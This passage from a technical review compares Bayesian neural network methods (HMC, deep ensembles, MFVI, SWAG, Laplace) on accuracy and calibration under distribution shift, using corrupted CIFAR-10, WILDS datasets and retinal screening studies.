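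*Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 242,000 photographs from 32 datasets and found no method that was best across three eye diseases and three pretrained models. For diabetic retinopathy, one of the models had an ECE of 0.045 on its own and 0.044 with either MC dropout or an ensemble. This is weak evidence about deep ensembles, because the five members shared a frozen network and differed only in their final layer and training split.

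Approximate Bayesian methods also give no guarantee of how often they are right. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* instead uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible grades and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. The standard guarantee assumes that the calibration images resemble those the clinic will see, so it can fail in a new country too.

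*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) did test a move between datasets. Mardhani trained several types of final layer on frozen features from RETFound, a network pretrained on retinal photographs. One type should give less certain predictions as an image's features move away from the training data. On APTOS, after the 20% of patients with the least certain predictions were referred, this layer missed no diseased patients among the rest. Without retraining, it missed 73% of the diseased patients in DDR, another public collection. Referring 20% there raised accuracy on the remaining patients from 59.9% to about 61.5%, but the share of diseased patients missed among them rose to 78%.

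Mardhani also tested whether a clinic could avoid missing disease without a Bayesian method by lowering the network's probability threshold for diagnosis. With a threshold of 3%, an ordinary final layer trained on DDR caught every diseased patient but produced 928 false alarms among roughly 1,030 healthy patients.

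## Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a reference on corrupted CIFAR-10

One reviewer of the Google study attributed the decline in Bayesian uncertainty estimates under shift to crude approximations, but the posterior itself could also be the cause. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used a very large amount of computation to approximate the posterior much more closely, and found that the result did worse on corrupted images than an ensemble.

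### How HMC samples a posterior

HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface whose height is the negative log posterior density, so plausible weights lie in valleys. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for a fixed time, records where it ends up, and then repeats the process. Momentum can carry the particle a long way, so successive samples can differ a lot.

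The computer follows the motion in small steps. Write $f(\theta)=\log p(D\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta)$, $m$ for the momentum and $\Delta$ for the step size. One step consists of three updates:

$$m\leftarrow m+\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\Delta m,\qquad m\leftarrow m+\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla f(\theta)$$

These steps follow the true motion only approximately. To correct for the error, the algorithm accepts the new position $(\theta',m')$ with probability

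$$\min\Big\{1,\ \exp\big[f(\theta')-f(\theta)+\tfrac12\|m\|^2-\tfrac12\|m'\|^2\big]\Big\}$$

and otherwise records the old weights again. This correction makes HMC exact in the long run. SGLD and stochastic-gradient HMC skip it and estimate the gradient from small batches of data, which makes them much faster but biased.

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. Their main image network was a ResNet-20 without batch normalisation, a technique that makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch. Each weight had a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 0.447. They set the length of each trajectory to $\pi/2$ times that standard deviation, or 0.70, and the step size to 0.00001, so one sample took 70,248 steps, each requiring a gradient over all 40,960 training images. They ran three chains from different starting points, discarded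 the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240.

In total, the three chains needed about 61 million passes through the training data. An ensemble of 50 networks needed 25,000.

Izmailov and colleagues also trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly cropping and flipping the training images. Augmentation adds noise to the gradients and leaves the likelihood without a clear meaning. The lack of augmentation matters for later comparisons that use the same HMC samples.

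### Results on clean and corrupted photographs

The team measured how closely each method reproduced HMC's predictions. Agreement is the share of images for which the method and HMC choose the same class. Total variation compares the probabilities themselves:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac1N\sum_n\frac12\sum_k\big|\hat p_{nk}-p_{nk}\big|,$$

where $\hat p$ comes from HMC and $p$ from the other method. If HMC gives two classes 60% and 40% and a method gives them 90% and 10%, the two agree on the class but have a total variation of 0.30. With 55% and 45% against 45% and 55%, they disagree on the class but have a total variation of only 0.10.

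| ResNet-20 | Accuracy (%), clean | Accuracy (%), corrupted | Agreement (%), clean | Agreement (%), corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 | 94.0 | 86.0 | 0.133 |
| Single network | 83.4 | 71.0 | 85.5 | 72.0 | 0.334 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 77.0 | 91.5 | 79.3 | 0.220 |
| MFVI | 86.5 | 75.4 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 0.245 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 78.0 | 0.214 |
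| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 89.4 | 78.2 | 92.0 | 79.0 | 0.203 |
| The same, cyclical | 89.6 | 76.4 | 92.7 | 80.9 | 0.194 |
| The same, cyclical and preconditioned | 87.5 | 73.4 | 91.0 | 79.7 | 0.205 |

The figures for corrupted data are averages over all corruptions and severities. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two. "Cyclical" means the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls, and preconditioning rescales the steps for each weight.

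On clean images, HMC was six points more accurate than a single network and slightly more accurate than the ensemble of 50. Corruption lowered its accuracy by 19 points, compared with 12 for each of the other two. On corrupted images, HMC was about as accurate as the single network on average, but less accurate at high severities. At the highest severity of pixelation, HMC classified 44% of the images correctly and the single network 69%.

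HMC could still recognise images from other datasets. Its confidence separated CIFAR-10 photographs from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.853 for the ensemble. With CIFAR-100 images, which are harder to tell apart from CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.857 and 0.853. HMC's weakness therefore appeared on corrupted images of classes that the network knew.

Deep ensembles also came closer to HMC than MFVI did on both clean and corrupted images. This agrees with Wilson and Izmailov's result on a small regression problem.

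Izmailov and colleagues noticed that the two cyclical samplers reproduced HMC better than the simpler ones but were less robust, and they suggest that fidelity to the posterior can reduce robustness. The table supports this only weakly, because distance from HMC alone does not predict how robust a method is to corruption. The preconditioned sampler has almost the same total variation on corrupted images as plain stochastic-gradient HMC but is five points less accurate. The single network is furthest from HMC and nearly the least accurate.

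### Weights that the training data never use

A follow-up paper gives a precise reason why the posterior can be fragile. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, start from MNIST, where some pixels near the edge are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. In a fully connected network, each such pixel has a weight leading to every unit in the first layer. Call one of these weights $w$ and all the others $\theta_{\text{rest}}$. During training $w$ only ever multiplies zero, so the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior treats $w$ as independent of the other weights, then

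$$p(w,\theta_{\text{rest}}\mid D)\ \propto\ p(D\mid\theta_{\text{rest}})\,p(\theta_{\text{rest}})\,p(w)\ \propto\ p(\theta_{\text{rest}}\mid D)\,p(w).$$

The posterior of $w$ is the same as its prior, so each network that HMC samples has a random value of $w$. Ordinary training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, drives $w$ to zero because the training data have no effect on it. Both methods give the same predictions on clean test images. On noisy images, the pixel still has no effect on the single network, but every HMC sample multiplies the noise by a random weight.

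Many small disturbances add up. Suppose an image has 300 such pixels, the prior standard deviation is 0.1, as in the paper's MNIST experiments, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The disturbance to one unit's input then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{300\times0.1^2\times0.5^2}\approx0.87.$$

Averaging over many sampled networks does not remove this disturbance, because neural networks have nonlinear units. In a linear network, the disturbance would average to zero because the random weights have a mean of zero. A common nonlinear unit, the ReLU, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If a ReLU's input is $-0.5$ on the clean image, its output is zero. With the disturbance added, its output averages about 0.15 over the sampled networks, so later layers receive a signal that the clean image does not produce.

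Dead pixels are an extreme case of a more general problem. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in training. The data then determine only the sum of their weights, $w_1+w_2$, and the posterior over the difference $w_1-w_2$ is the same as its prior. Weight decay makes the two weights equal, because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares for a given sum. If noise makes the pixels differ by $\delta$, the unit's input changes by $(w_1-w_2)\delta/2$. This change is zero for the single network and random for each HMC sample. The paper proves the corresponding result for any direction in which the training inputs never vary, and extends the proof to convolutional networks, where the relevant inputs are the small patches that a filter covers.

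Real photographs rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so the experiments matter as much as the proofs. The experiments used the principal components of the training images, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Along the low-variance directions, the first-layer weights sampled by HMC were distributed almost exactly like the prior, while the single network's weights were close to zero. Adding noise to MNIST digits along the 50 lowest-variance directions hurt HMC badly but barely affected the single network. When the noise was added along the 50 highest-variance directions, the two were about equally robust.

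A shortage of training data should cause the same problem, because fewer images leave more directions undetermined. With 50 training digits, HMC was 53.4% accurate and the single network 66.4%. With 100 digits, the figures were 65.4% and 74.3%, and with 1,000, both were about 90% accurate. This is good evidence for the explanation, since these tests involved no corruption.

The corruption results mostly fit this explanation too. On CIFAR-10, HMC did worse than the single network on every type of noise, and on MNIST it did relatively well on rotation, scaling and shearing, which tend to preserve the relations between pixels. Blur is harder to explain. It also hurt HMC badly in the earlier ResNet-20 experiments, yet it makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so it should not push images in the directions that the training data left undetermined.

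### A prior that follows the inputs

If the trouble comes from the prior, a different prior should help. Izmailov and colleagues propose one for the first layer that they call EmpCov. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the training inputs, after centring them at zero. The prior for the weights into one unit is

$$w\sim\mathcal N(0,\ \alpha\Sigma+\varepsilon I),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a principal component with variance $\sigma_i^2$, the prior variance is $\alpha\sigma_i^2+\varepsilon$. Weights on a dead pixel then have a variance of only $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.0001, the disturbance in the example would fall from 0.87 to 0.087. For convolutional networks, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of image patches. The prior depends on the training images but not on their labels.

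This prior clearly improved HMC for a fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, especially on noise and on digits or photographs from another dataset. On corrupted CIFAR-10, HMC with this prior was the only version of HMC that consistently matched an ensemble of ten networks on log-likelihood and ECE. The paper reports these results as charts.

Even with the new EmpCov prior, HMC did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. EmpCov alone also helped little for a convolutional network on MNIST, which needed a second prior that also restricts the sum of each filter's weights. That sum matters when a corruption such as fog brightens a whole patch.

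EmpCov did not help when a shift removed a misleading clue, either. In one experiment, ten pixels in the training images revealed the class, but the test images lacked this signal. A fully connected network sampled by HMC was 90.8% accurate with the ordinary prior and 86.9% with EmpCov. The ten pixels varied strongly across the training images, so EmpCov allowed them large weights.

A simpler remedy is to lower the posterior temperature $T$, which is unrelated to the temperature in temperature scaling. The sampler raises the whole posterior density to the power $1/T$, so a $T$ below 1 narrows the distribution. With a Gaussian prior and $T=0.01$, the standard deviation of weights that the data don't constrain falls to a tenth of its original value. Lowering the temperature made HMC more robust to some kinds of noise, as the mechanism predicts. But on MNIST it worsened results for brightness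 and added stripes, and the average over all corruptions barely changed.

HMC with the ordinary prior and HMC with EmpCov both sample accurately from a posterior, but they behave very differently under shift, so what it means to get "closer to the posterior" depends on the prior. The prior seems to matter little on familiar data, where HMC beat a single network at every prior width tested in the first paper.

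### Which approximations share the fault

Weight decay shrinks the weights on unused inputs to near zero in each member of a deep ensemble, as it does in a single network, and this protects the ensemble when those inputs are corrupted. Without weight decay, these weights stay at their random starting values, which differ between members, so the ensemble would partly share HMC's problem. SWAG and MC dropout also rely on ordinary training, so Izmailov and colleagues expect both to avoid most of the damage.

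They also count MFVI among the robust methods, but its formula suggests that this holds only in some cases. For a dead pixel, the data term does not depend on the weight, and the KL term is smallest when the weight's Gaussian equals the prior, so MFVI should behave exactly like HMC. For two pixels that are always equal, MFVI is protected because its independent Gaussians can fix the sum of the two weights only if both are narrow. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 0.1 and the data fix the sum to within about 0.01. The difference between the weights then has a standard deviation of 0.141 under the true posterior, the same as under the prior, but only 0.014 under MFVI.

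A Laplace approximation over all the weights should have the same problem. The loss has no curvature along an unused weight, so only the prior limits the Gaussian's width in that direction. The last-layer version keeps the first layer's weights at their trained values, which avoids the problem at the input, but it can still occur in a later layer if a unit always outputs zero during training.

This account does not easily explain why SGLD was the most accurate method on corrupted images, since SGLD targets the same posterior as HMC and should leave unused weights just as free.

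### The 2021 competition

*Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* reports on a NeurIPS 2021 competition to see how closely methods that need less computation could reproduce HMC. One track used CIFAR-10 alone, and an extended track added retinal photographs, other medical images and regression problems with gaps in the training data. For classification, the organisers scored entries on agreement and total variation, which measure how closely an entry's predictions match HMC's, whether or not HMC's are correct.

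The competition's rules allowed data augmentation, but the organisers reminded entrants on the question-and-answer page, *Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning*, that HMC had not used any. A group at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, announced in Team ApproxBayes' *Neurips* (2021) that it had won both tracks. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) reports that, among hundreds of submissions, the winning entries all covered several regions of the posterior. This shows that covering several regions helps to imitate HMC, which is consistent with the ensemble's lead over MFVI in the earlier table.

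### Similarity to HMC and quality under corruption

Seligmann and colleagues mainly studied natural shifts, but they also used the published HMC samples for a wider comparison on corrupted CIFAR-10. The table gives their results at severity 3. iVON is a variant of MFVI with a different training algorithm.

| CIFAR-10-C, severity 3 | Accuracy | ECE | Signed error | NLL | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
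|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.805 | 0.128 | −0.128 | 0.863 | 0.778 | 0.309 |
| MC dropout | 0.777 | 0.047 | −0.047 | 0.733 | 0.796 | 0.232 |
| MFVI | 0.735 | 0.154 | −0.154 | 1.296 | 0.774 | 0.286 |
| SWAG | 0.806 | 0.032 | +0.031 | 0.593 | 0.783 | 0.228 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.838 | 0.027 | −0.027 | 0.518 | 0.805 | 0.253 |
| MC dropout ensemble | 0.805 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.594 | 0.823 | 0.196 |
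| MFVI ensemble | 0.786 | 0.033 | −0.026 | 0.741 | 0.830 | 0.204 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.839 | 0.117 | +0.117 | 0.556 | 0.818 | 0.186 |
| iVON ensemble | 0.783 | 0.069 | +0.068 | 0.666 | 0.821 | 0.179 |
| HMC | 0.724 | 0.020 | +0.017 | 0.833 | 1 | 0 |

The iVON ensemble has the lowest total variation from HMC, but the deep ensemble's accuracy is more than five points higher and its ECE and NLL are lower. MultiSWAG is also closer to HMC than the deep ensemble is. It has the same accuracy as the deep ensemble but is much worse calibrated at this severity because it is underconfident.

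HMC's low accuracy may partly reflect a difference in data augmentation. Seligmann and colleagues do not state whether they augmented the training images for their other methods, but they very probably did. Their single network was 92.5% accurate on clean images, compared with 83.4% for the one trained without augmentation in the first HMC study. Augmentation would also explain why HMC beat the deep ensemble on clean images in that study but is less accurate than the ensemble here (90.3% against 94.4%). The table therefore cannot show how much of HMC's low accuracy under corruption is due to the posterior itself. The first study is better evidence on this because it trained all its methods without augmentation.

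Seligmann and colleagues conclude that SWAG, MC dropout and iVON approximate the posterior better than a deep ensemble even without ensembling. They do on total variation, but at severity 3 the deep ensemble has higher agreement with HMC than any of the three. The measures differ because total variation also depends on a method's overall confidence. For any image, the total variation between two methods is at least as large as the difference in their confidence. Subtracting the signed error from accuracy gives an average confidence of 86.5% for the deep ensemble and 70.7% for HMC. The ensemble's total variation must therefore be at least 0.158, which is well over half of its actual value of 0.253. MultiSWAG's average confidence differs from HMC's by only 0.015. Because HMC makes cautious predictions, other cautious methods are closer to it on total variation.

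The same subtraction shows how confidence follows accuracy as the damage grows. Each cell gives accuracy and then average confidence, in per cent.

| | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.5 / 97.0 | 87.2 / 95.2 | 80.5 / 93.3 | 68.9 / 90.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4 / 94.1 | 90.3 / 90.6 | 83.8 / 86.5 | 73.3 / 80.8 |
| SWAG | 92.1 / 87.9 | 87.6 / 82.9 | 80.6 / 77.5 | 69.6 / 70.8 |
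| MultiSWAG | 94.0 / 84.1 | 90.0 / 78.3 | 83.9 / 72.2 | 72.8 / 64.6 |
| HMC | 90.3 / 83.5 | 83.4 / 77.0 | 72.4 / 70.7 | 59.2 / 64.6 |

HMC's ECE is only 0.020 at severity 3 because HMC is shifting from underconfidence to overconfidence there. It is underconfident by about seven points on clean images and overconfident by about five at severity 5, since its accuracy falls by 31 points over that range and its confidence by only 19. Even this close approximation to the posterior does not keep confidence in line with accuracy, contrary to what the reviewer of the Google study expected.

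MultiSWAG's confidence falls by 20 points and its accuracy by 21, so it stays underconfident by roughly the same amount. A temperature below 1, fitted on clean images, might remove much of that underconfidence. The deep ensemble is almost perfectly calibrated on clean images, but its confidence falls by only 13 points while its accuracy falls by 21.

This helps explain MultiSWAG's lead under strong corruption in Wilson and Izmailov's experiments. Here its NLL is worse than the deep ensemble's on clean images (0.258 against 0.174) and at severities 1 and 3, but better at severity 5 (0.841 against 0.937). At severity 5 it is no more accurate than the ensemble, and its ECE is slightly higher (0.082 against 0.075). However, MultiSWAG's errors in calibration come from underconfidence and the ensemble's from overconfidence, which probably explains MultiSWAG's lower NLL.

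In the first HMC study, by Izmailov and colleagues, MFVI was four points more accurate than a single network on corrupted images, but in the comparison by Seligmann and colleagues it is seven points less accurate at severity 3 and ten points less at severity 5. The two studies trained MFVI differently, with Izmailov and colleagues starting its means from an already trained network. MC dropout is also less accurate than the single network at both severities, although it should largely escape the problem of unused weights. Either the protection from this problem is less complete than the theory suggests, or MFVI and MC dropout have other weaknesses on corrupted images.

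### Disagreement between the HMC chains

All these distances rely on the HMC samples representing the true posterior. Seligmann and colleagues note that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) have criticised the samples because different chains make different predictions. In the first HMC study, one chain chose the same class as the other two combined on 94% of clean images but only 86% of corrupted ones. If every chain had explored the whole posterior thoroughly, they should have agreed on almost every image.

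Izmailov and colleagues checked convergence with a standard statistic, $\hat R$, which compares the variation across all the chains with that inside each one. A value near 1 means a single chain covers about the same range as all of them together. On clean CIFAR-10 images, $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities. It was very large for some individual weights, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space. They argue that predictions matter more than weights, and acknowledge that nobody can prove such a chain has converged.

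The disagreement limits how precisely we can rank methods by their closeness to HMC, especially on corrupted images. The best sampler in the first study agreed with HMC on 81% of those images, not far below HMC's 86% agreement with itself. The finding that HMC is fragile is better supported, because the proof about unused weights applies to the exact posterior and so does not depend on whether any chain converged.

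## Real-world shifts in the WILDS datasets

The ten WILDS datasets allow a similar comparison of methods on natural shifts. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes only datasets whose shift clearly lowered the performance of ordinary networks, and it leaves out several real shifts that did little damage. The collection is therefore not a representative sample of real-world shifts.

Seligmann and colleagues used six of the ten datasets to compare Bayesian methods, deep ensembles and ensembles of Bayesian networks. In five of the six tasks, they fine-tuned a pretrained network, continuing its training on the new data.

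### The six tasks

| Task | What the network predicts | What differs in the test data | Network | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | wealth of an area in Africa, from a satellite image | countries | ResNet-18, trained from scratch | lower of the urban and rural correlations |
| iWildCam | which of 182 animal species a camera trap photographed | camera locations | ResNet-50 | macro F1 |
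| FMoW | which of 62 building or land uses a satellite image shows | years (before 2013 in training, 2016 or later in testing) | DenseNet-121 | accuracy in the worst of five world regions |
| RxRx1 | which of 1,139 genetic treatments some cells received | laboratory batches | ResNet-50 | accuracy |
| CivilComments | whether an online comment is toxic | weight given to each demographic group | DistilBERT | accuracy on the worst group |
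| Amazon | the star rating that goes with a product review | reviewers | DistilBERT | accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |

DistilBERT is a small pretrained language model. The F1 score for a species combines the share of its photographs that the network recognizes with the share of the network's identifications of that species that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores with equal weight, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. The worst-group scores have a similar purpose, since a high average can hide poor results for a region or group with few examples.

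Seligmann and colleagues also tried a seventh dataset, in which the task is to detect tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. Koh and colleagues had found that a network with ordinary training was 93.2% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals and 70.3% accurate on slides from the new one. This gap disappeared when batch normalisation used statistics from the test images instead of those stored during training. Seligmann and colleagues left the dataset out of the main comparison because most of the drop in accuracy came from the normalisation and had little to do with uncertainty about the weights.

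### Methods and budgets

The comparison covers MC dropout, SWAG, last-layer Laplace, MFVI and two related methods, Rank-1 and iVON. On the fine-tuned networks, the variational methods treat only the final layers as uncertain. Another method, Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), trains several copies of a network together and adds a term to the loss that pushes their weights apart. It resembles a deep ensemble, except that its members cannot train independently, and it took five to ten times as long to train as a single network.

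Each Bayesian network made its predictions by averaging over ten samples. The ensembles had five members, or four for the toxic comments. To build several ensembles with little extra training, the team trained one more network than a single ensemble needed and left out a different one each time. As in the retinal benchmark, the ensembles share members, so their published 95% intervals are probably too narrow.

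Most settings came from Koh and colleagues, who had chosen them for ordinary training. Seligmann and colleagues searched for better settings only when a method performed unexpectedly badly.

### Animals, land use and cells

The table gives results on shifted images. For land use, both columns refer to the worst region.

| | Animals, macro F1 | Animals, ECE | Land use, accuracy (%) | Land use, ECE | Cells, accuracy (%) | Cells, ECE |
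|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.280 | 0.140 | 31.0 | 0.526 | 8.3 | 0.262 |
| MC dropout | 0.274 | 0.138 | 30.7 | 0.520 | 8.3 | 0.288 |
| SWAG | 0.302 | 0.117 | 30.8 | 0.501 | 8.6 | 0.301 |
| Laplace | 0.270 | 0.053 | 21.2 | 0.590 | 1.0 | 0.099 |
| MFVI | 0.282 | 0.097 | 30.6 | 0.448 | 3.8 | 0.045 |
| Rank-1 | 0.265 | 0.078 | 29.6 | 0.497 | 4.3 | 0.078 |
| iVON | 0.265 | 0.088 | 30.0 | 0.514 | 0.3 | 0.009 |
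| SVGD | 0.260 | 0.146 | 31.0 | 0.526 | 8.1 | 0.382 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.312 | 0.019 | 34.2 | 0.271 | 12.2 | 0.071 |
| MC dropout ensemble | 0.316 | 0.014 | 35.3 | 0.253 | 12.1 | 0.081 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.337 | 0.033 | 33.8 | 0.270 | 12.6 | 0.085 |
| Laplace ensemble | 0.304 | 0.046 | 30.1 | 0.123 | not reported | not reported |
| MFVI ensemble | 0.312 | 0.015 | 33.9 | 0.233 | not reported | not reported |
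| iVON ensemble | 0.299 | 0.019 | 34.1 | 0.241 | not reported | not reported |

The deep ensemble beats the single network on every measure. It roughly halves the calibration error on land use and reduces it by much more on the other two tasks. Ensembles of Bayesian networks add little further improvement, although MultiSWAG has a clearly higher F1 score on the animal task and the dropout ensemble gains about one point on land use.

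The image results support the paper's conclusion that applying Bayesian methods to the last layers significantly improves calibration, but not its conclusion that this also significantly improves accuracy. Last-layer MFVI was about as accurate as the single network on the animal and land-use images, and less than half as accurate on the cell images.

The low calibration errors on cells can be misleading. iVON has the lowest, at 0.009, but its accuracy is 0.3%, compared with 0.09% for random guessing. It is well calibrated because it assigns low confidence to every prediction. NLL is more informative for this task. Assigning equal probability to all 1,139 treatments would give an NLL of 7.04. The single network does worse, at 7.20, while the deep ensemble reaches 5.68.

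All the networks had low accuracy on the cell images. Koh and colleagues reached 29.9% with ordinary training and the same three image channels, more than twice the accuracy of the best ensemble in the table. Seligmann and colleagues do not explain the difference, and their ranking on this task compares networks that had learned much less than they could have.

Laplace had the best calibration of any method without ensembling on the animal dataset, but it lost a third of the single network's accuracy on the land-use dataset and nearly all of it on the cell dataset. Using too few samples was part of the problem. On cells, increasing the number of samples from ten to 100 raised accuracy from 1.0% to 6.1% and lowered the ECE to 0.037. On land use, 100 samples made no difference, and 1,000 raised worst-region accuracy only to 24.3%. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that the approximation itself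 fails on these tasks. However, they sampled from the Gaussian to treat all methods alike, whereas *Laplace Redux* recommends a formula that avoids sampling. That formula had preserved the single network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the poor results may not apply when Laplace is used with it.

The results for familiar cameras probably contain an error. According to the paper, most ensembles were less accurate than single networks on these cameras, which would be surprising. But the deep ensemble's results are almost identical for familiar and new cameras, with 75.2% accuracy on both and NLLs of 1.067 and 1.068. The single network's accuracy differs by ten points between the two. Someone probably copied the ensemble results for new cameras into the table for familiar ones. The Laplace ensemble's results do differ between familiar and new cameras, and on familiar cameras it was more accurate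 than a single Laplace network (83.6% against 81.0%).

### Poverty from satellite images

PovertyMap is a regression task, so the network predicts a number and a range around it. Seligmann and colleagues measure calibration by checking how often the true value falls inside the range. For a stated probability $\rho$, let $p_{\mathrm{obs}}(\rho)$ be the share of true values inside the interval that should contain a share $\rho$ of them. The signed error averages the gap over ten values of $\rho$:

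$$\mathrm{sQCE}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_{\mathrm{obs}}(\rho_m)-\rho_m\big)$$

If a model's 80% intervals contain only half of the true values, that level contributes $-0.3$. As in classification, a negative total means overconfidence.

| New countries | Correlation | Signed error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.487 ± 0.074 | −0.382 | 11.9 |
| MC dropout | 0.491 ± 0.079 | −0.316 | 6.9 |
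| SWAG | 0.473 ± 0.078 | −0.386 | 12.6 |
| Laplace | 0.473 ± 0.072 | −0.387 | 12.6 |
| MFVI | 0.500 ± 0.072 | −0.333 | 7.9 |
| Rank-1 | 0.509 ± 0.069 | −0.212 | 3.6 |
| SVGD | 0.497 ± 0.070 | −0.255 | 5.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.520 ± 0.075 | −0.283 | 6.1 |
| MC dropout ensemble | 0.516 ± 0.078 | −0.271 | 5.1 |
| Laplace ensemble | 0.516 ± 0.080 | −0.265 | 5.6 |

The correlations are too uncertain to rank these methods. The intervals are wide mainly because each of the five runs held out different countries, some harder than others. Comparing two methods on the same countries would remove much of that variation, but the paper does not report each run's results. iVON had only one run, with a correlation of 0.249.

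The methods differ more in calibration, and Rank-1 does best. But every method started with intervals that were far too narrow. The team fixed the standard deviation of the noise at 0.1, the value that a single network learned in training, because fitting it made the variational methods unstable. With a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, a single network has an NLL of

$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{2\sigma^2},$$

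where MSE is its mean squared error. Its MSE in new countries was 0.267, so its typical error was about 0.52, five times the assumed noise. The formula gives an NLL of 12.0, which agrees with the table.

A simple correction to the noise level would have helped far more than any Bayesian method. The single network's MSE on test images from familiar countries was 0.177, which suggests a noise standard deviation of 0.42. With that value, its NLL in new countries would have been 0.81, compared with 3.6 for Rank-1. The published ranking therefore mostly reflects how much disagreement between samples widened the intervals. A fairer test would first fit the noise level for each method on validation data, much as temperature scaling adjusts a classifier's confidence.

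### Confidence before and after ensembling

The signed calibration error shows how ensembles achieve their results. For the classification tasks, the table lists average confidence, which is accuracy minus this error. The accuracy used is overall accuracy, except for land use, where it is accuracy in the worst region. The last column shows how much ensembling lowered the NLL.

| | Single network, accuracy / confidence (%) | Deep ensemble, accuracy / confidence (%) | Fall in NLL |
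|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 70.8 / 84.8 | 75.2 / 76.7 | 0.446 |
| Land use | 31.0 / 83.6 | 34.2 / 61.3 | 1.993 |
| Cells | 8.3 / 34.5 | 12.2 / 18.3 | 1.520 |
| Toxic comments | 91.6 / 92.8 | 91.6 / 92.6 | 0.003 |
| Product reviews | 65.5 / 72.2 | 65.9 / 71.7 | 0.015 |

On the image tasks, ensembling raised accuracy and lowered confidence. Both changes increase the signed error, which is an improvement for an overconfident network until the error passes zero. On the land use task, the ensemble's confidence fell by 22 points but was still 27 points too high.

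Ensembling can turn an overconfident model into an underconfident one. On the animal photographs, it moved Laplace's signed calibration error from −0.052 (overconfident) to +0.046 (underconfident). The ordinary ECE fell only from 0.053 to 0.046 because it ignores the direction of the error.

The harm is clearer on a small housing dataset without shift, which Seligmann and colleagues tested separately. A single network's signed error there was −0.018, and a deep ensemble's was +0.099. The ensemble still forecast better than the single network, with a squared error of 6.0 instead of 10.7 and an NLL of 2.33 instead of 2.64. Ensembling MFVI moved its signed error from −0.006 to +0.172 and made its NLL slightly worse.

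### Toxic comments and product reviews

| | Comments, worst-group accuracy (%) | Comments, overall accuracy (%) | Comments, overall NLL | Reviews, 10th-percentile accuracy (%) | Reviews, signed error | Reviews, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 42.0 | 91.6 | 0.207 | 45.3 | −0.067 | 0.815 |
| MC dropout | 32.6 | 91.8 | 0.204 | 44.7 | −0.019 | 0.789 |
| SWAG | 44.8 | 87.7 | 0.396 | 43.6 | +0.031 | 0.840 |
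| Laplace | 42.4 | 91.6 | 0.207 | 45.5 | −0.067 | 0.816 |
| MFVI | 53.7 | 91.8 | 0.333 | 52.7 | −0.154 | 0.898 |
| Rank-1 | 54.0 | 91.7 | 0.319 | 52.7 | −0.173 | 0.923 |
| iVON | 48.0 | 91.9 | 0.299 | 45.8 | −0.053 | 0.794 |
| SVGD | 38.4 | 91.5 | 0.208 | 45.6 | −0.049 | 0.793 |
| Deep ensemble | 41.9 | 91.6 | 0.204 | 45.3 | −0.058 | 0.800 |
| MC dropout ensemble | 32.6 | 91.9 | 0.203 | 45.1 | −0.012 | 0.780 |
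| MultiSWAG | 42.9 | 90.1 | 0.388 | 44.3 | +0.040 | 0.828 |
| MFVI ensemble | 52.5 | 92.2 | 0.265 | 53.3 | −0.105 | 0.748 |
| iVON ensemble | 46.5 | 92.4 | 0.240 | 45.9 | −0.045 | 0.779 |

On the reviews and comments, the deep ensemble is no more accurate than a single network on either main score. MFVI and Rank-1 score highest by a wide margin, although MFVI did worst in many earlier comparisons. Both are also the most overconfident methods on the reviews, and their NLL on the comments is much worse than the single network's. A user who needs reliable probabilities would have to correct the confidence of either method before using it.

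MFVI's lead in accuracy is less impressive beside the original WILDS results. Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT in the ordinary way and got 56.0% on the comments and 53.8% on the reviews, slightly more than MFVI did. The single network in the later comparison is 14 points below that baseline on comments and 8.5 points below on reviews, so MFVI may have avoided a training problem that held the other methods back. MFVI was also more accurate on reviews by familiar reviewers, at 73.0% against 67.8%, so most of its advantage was unrelated to shift.

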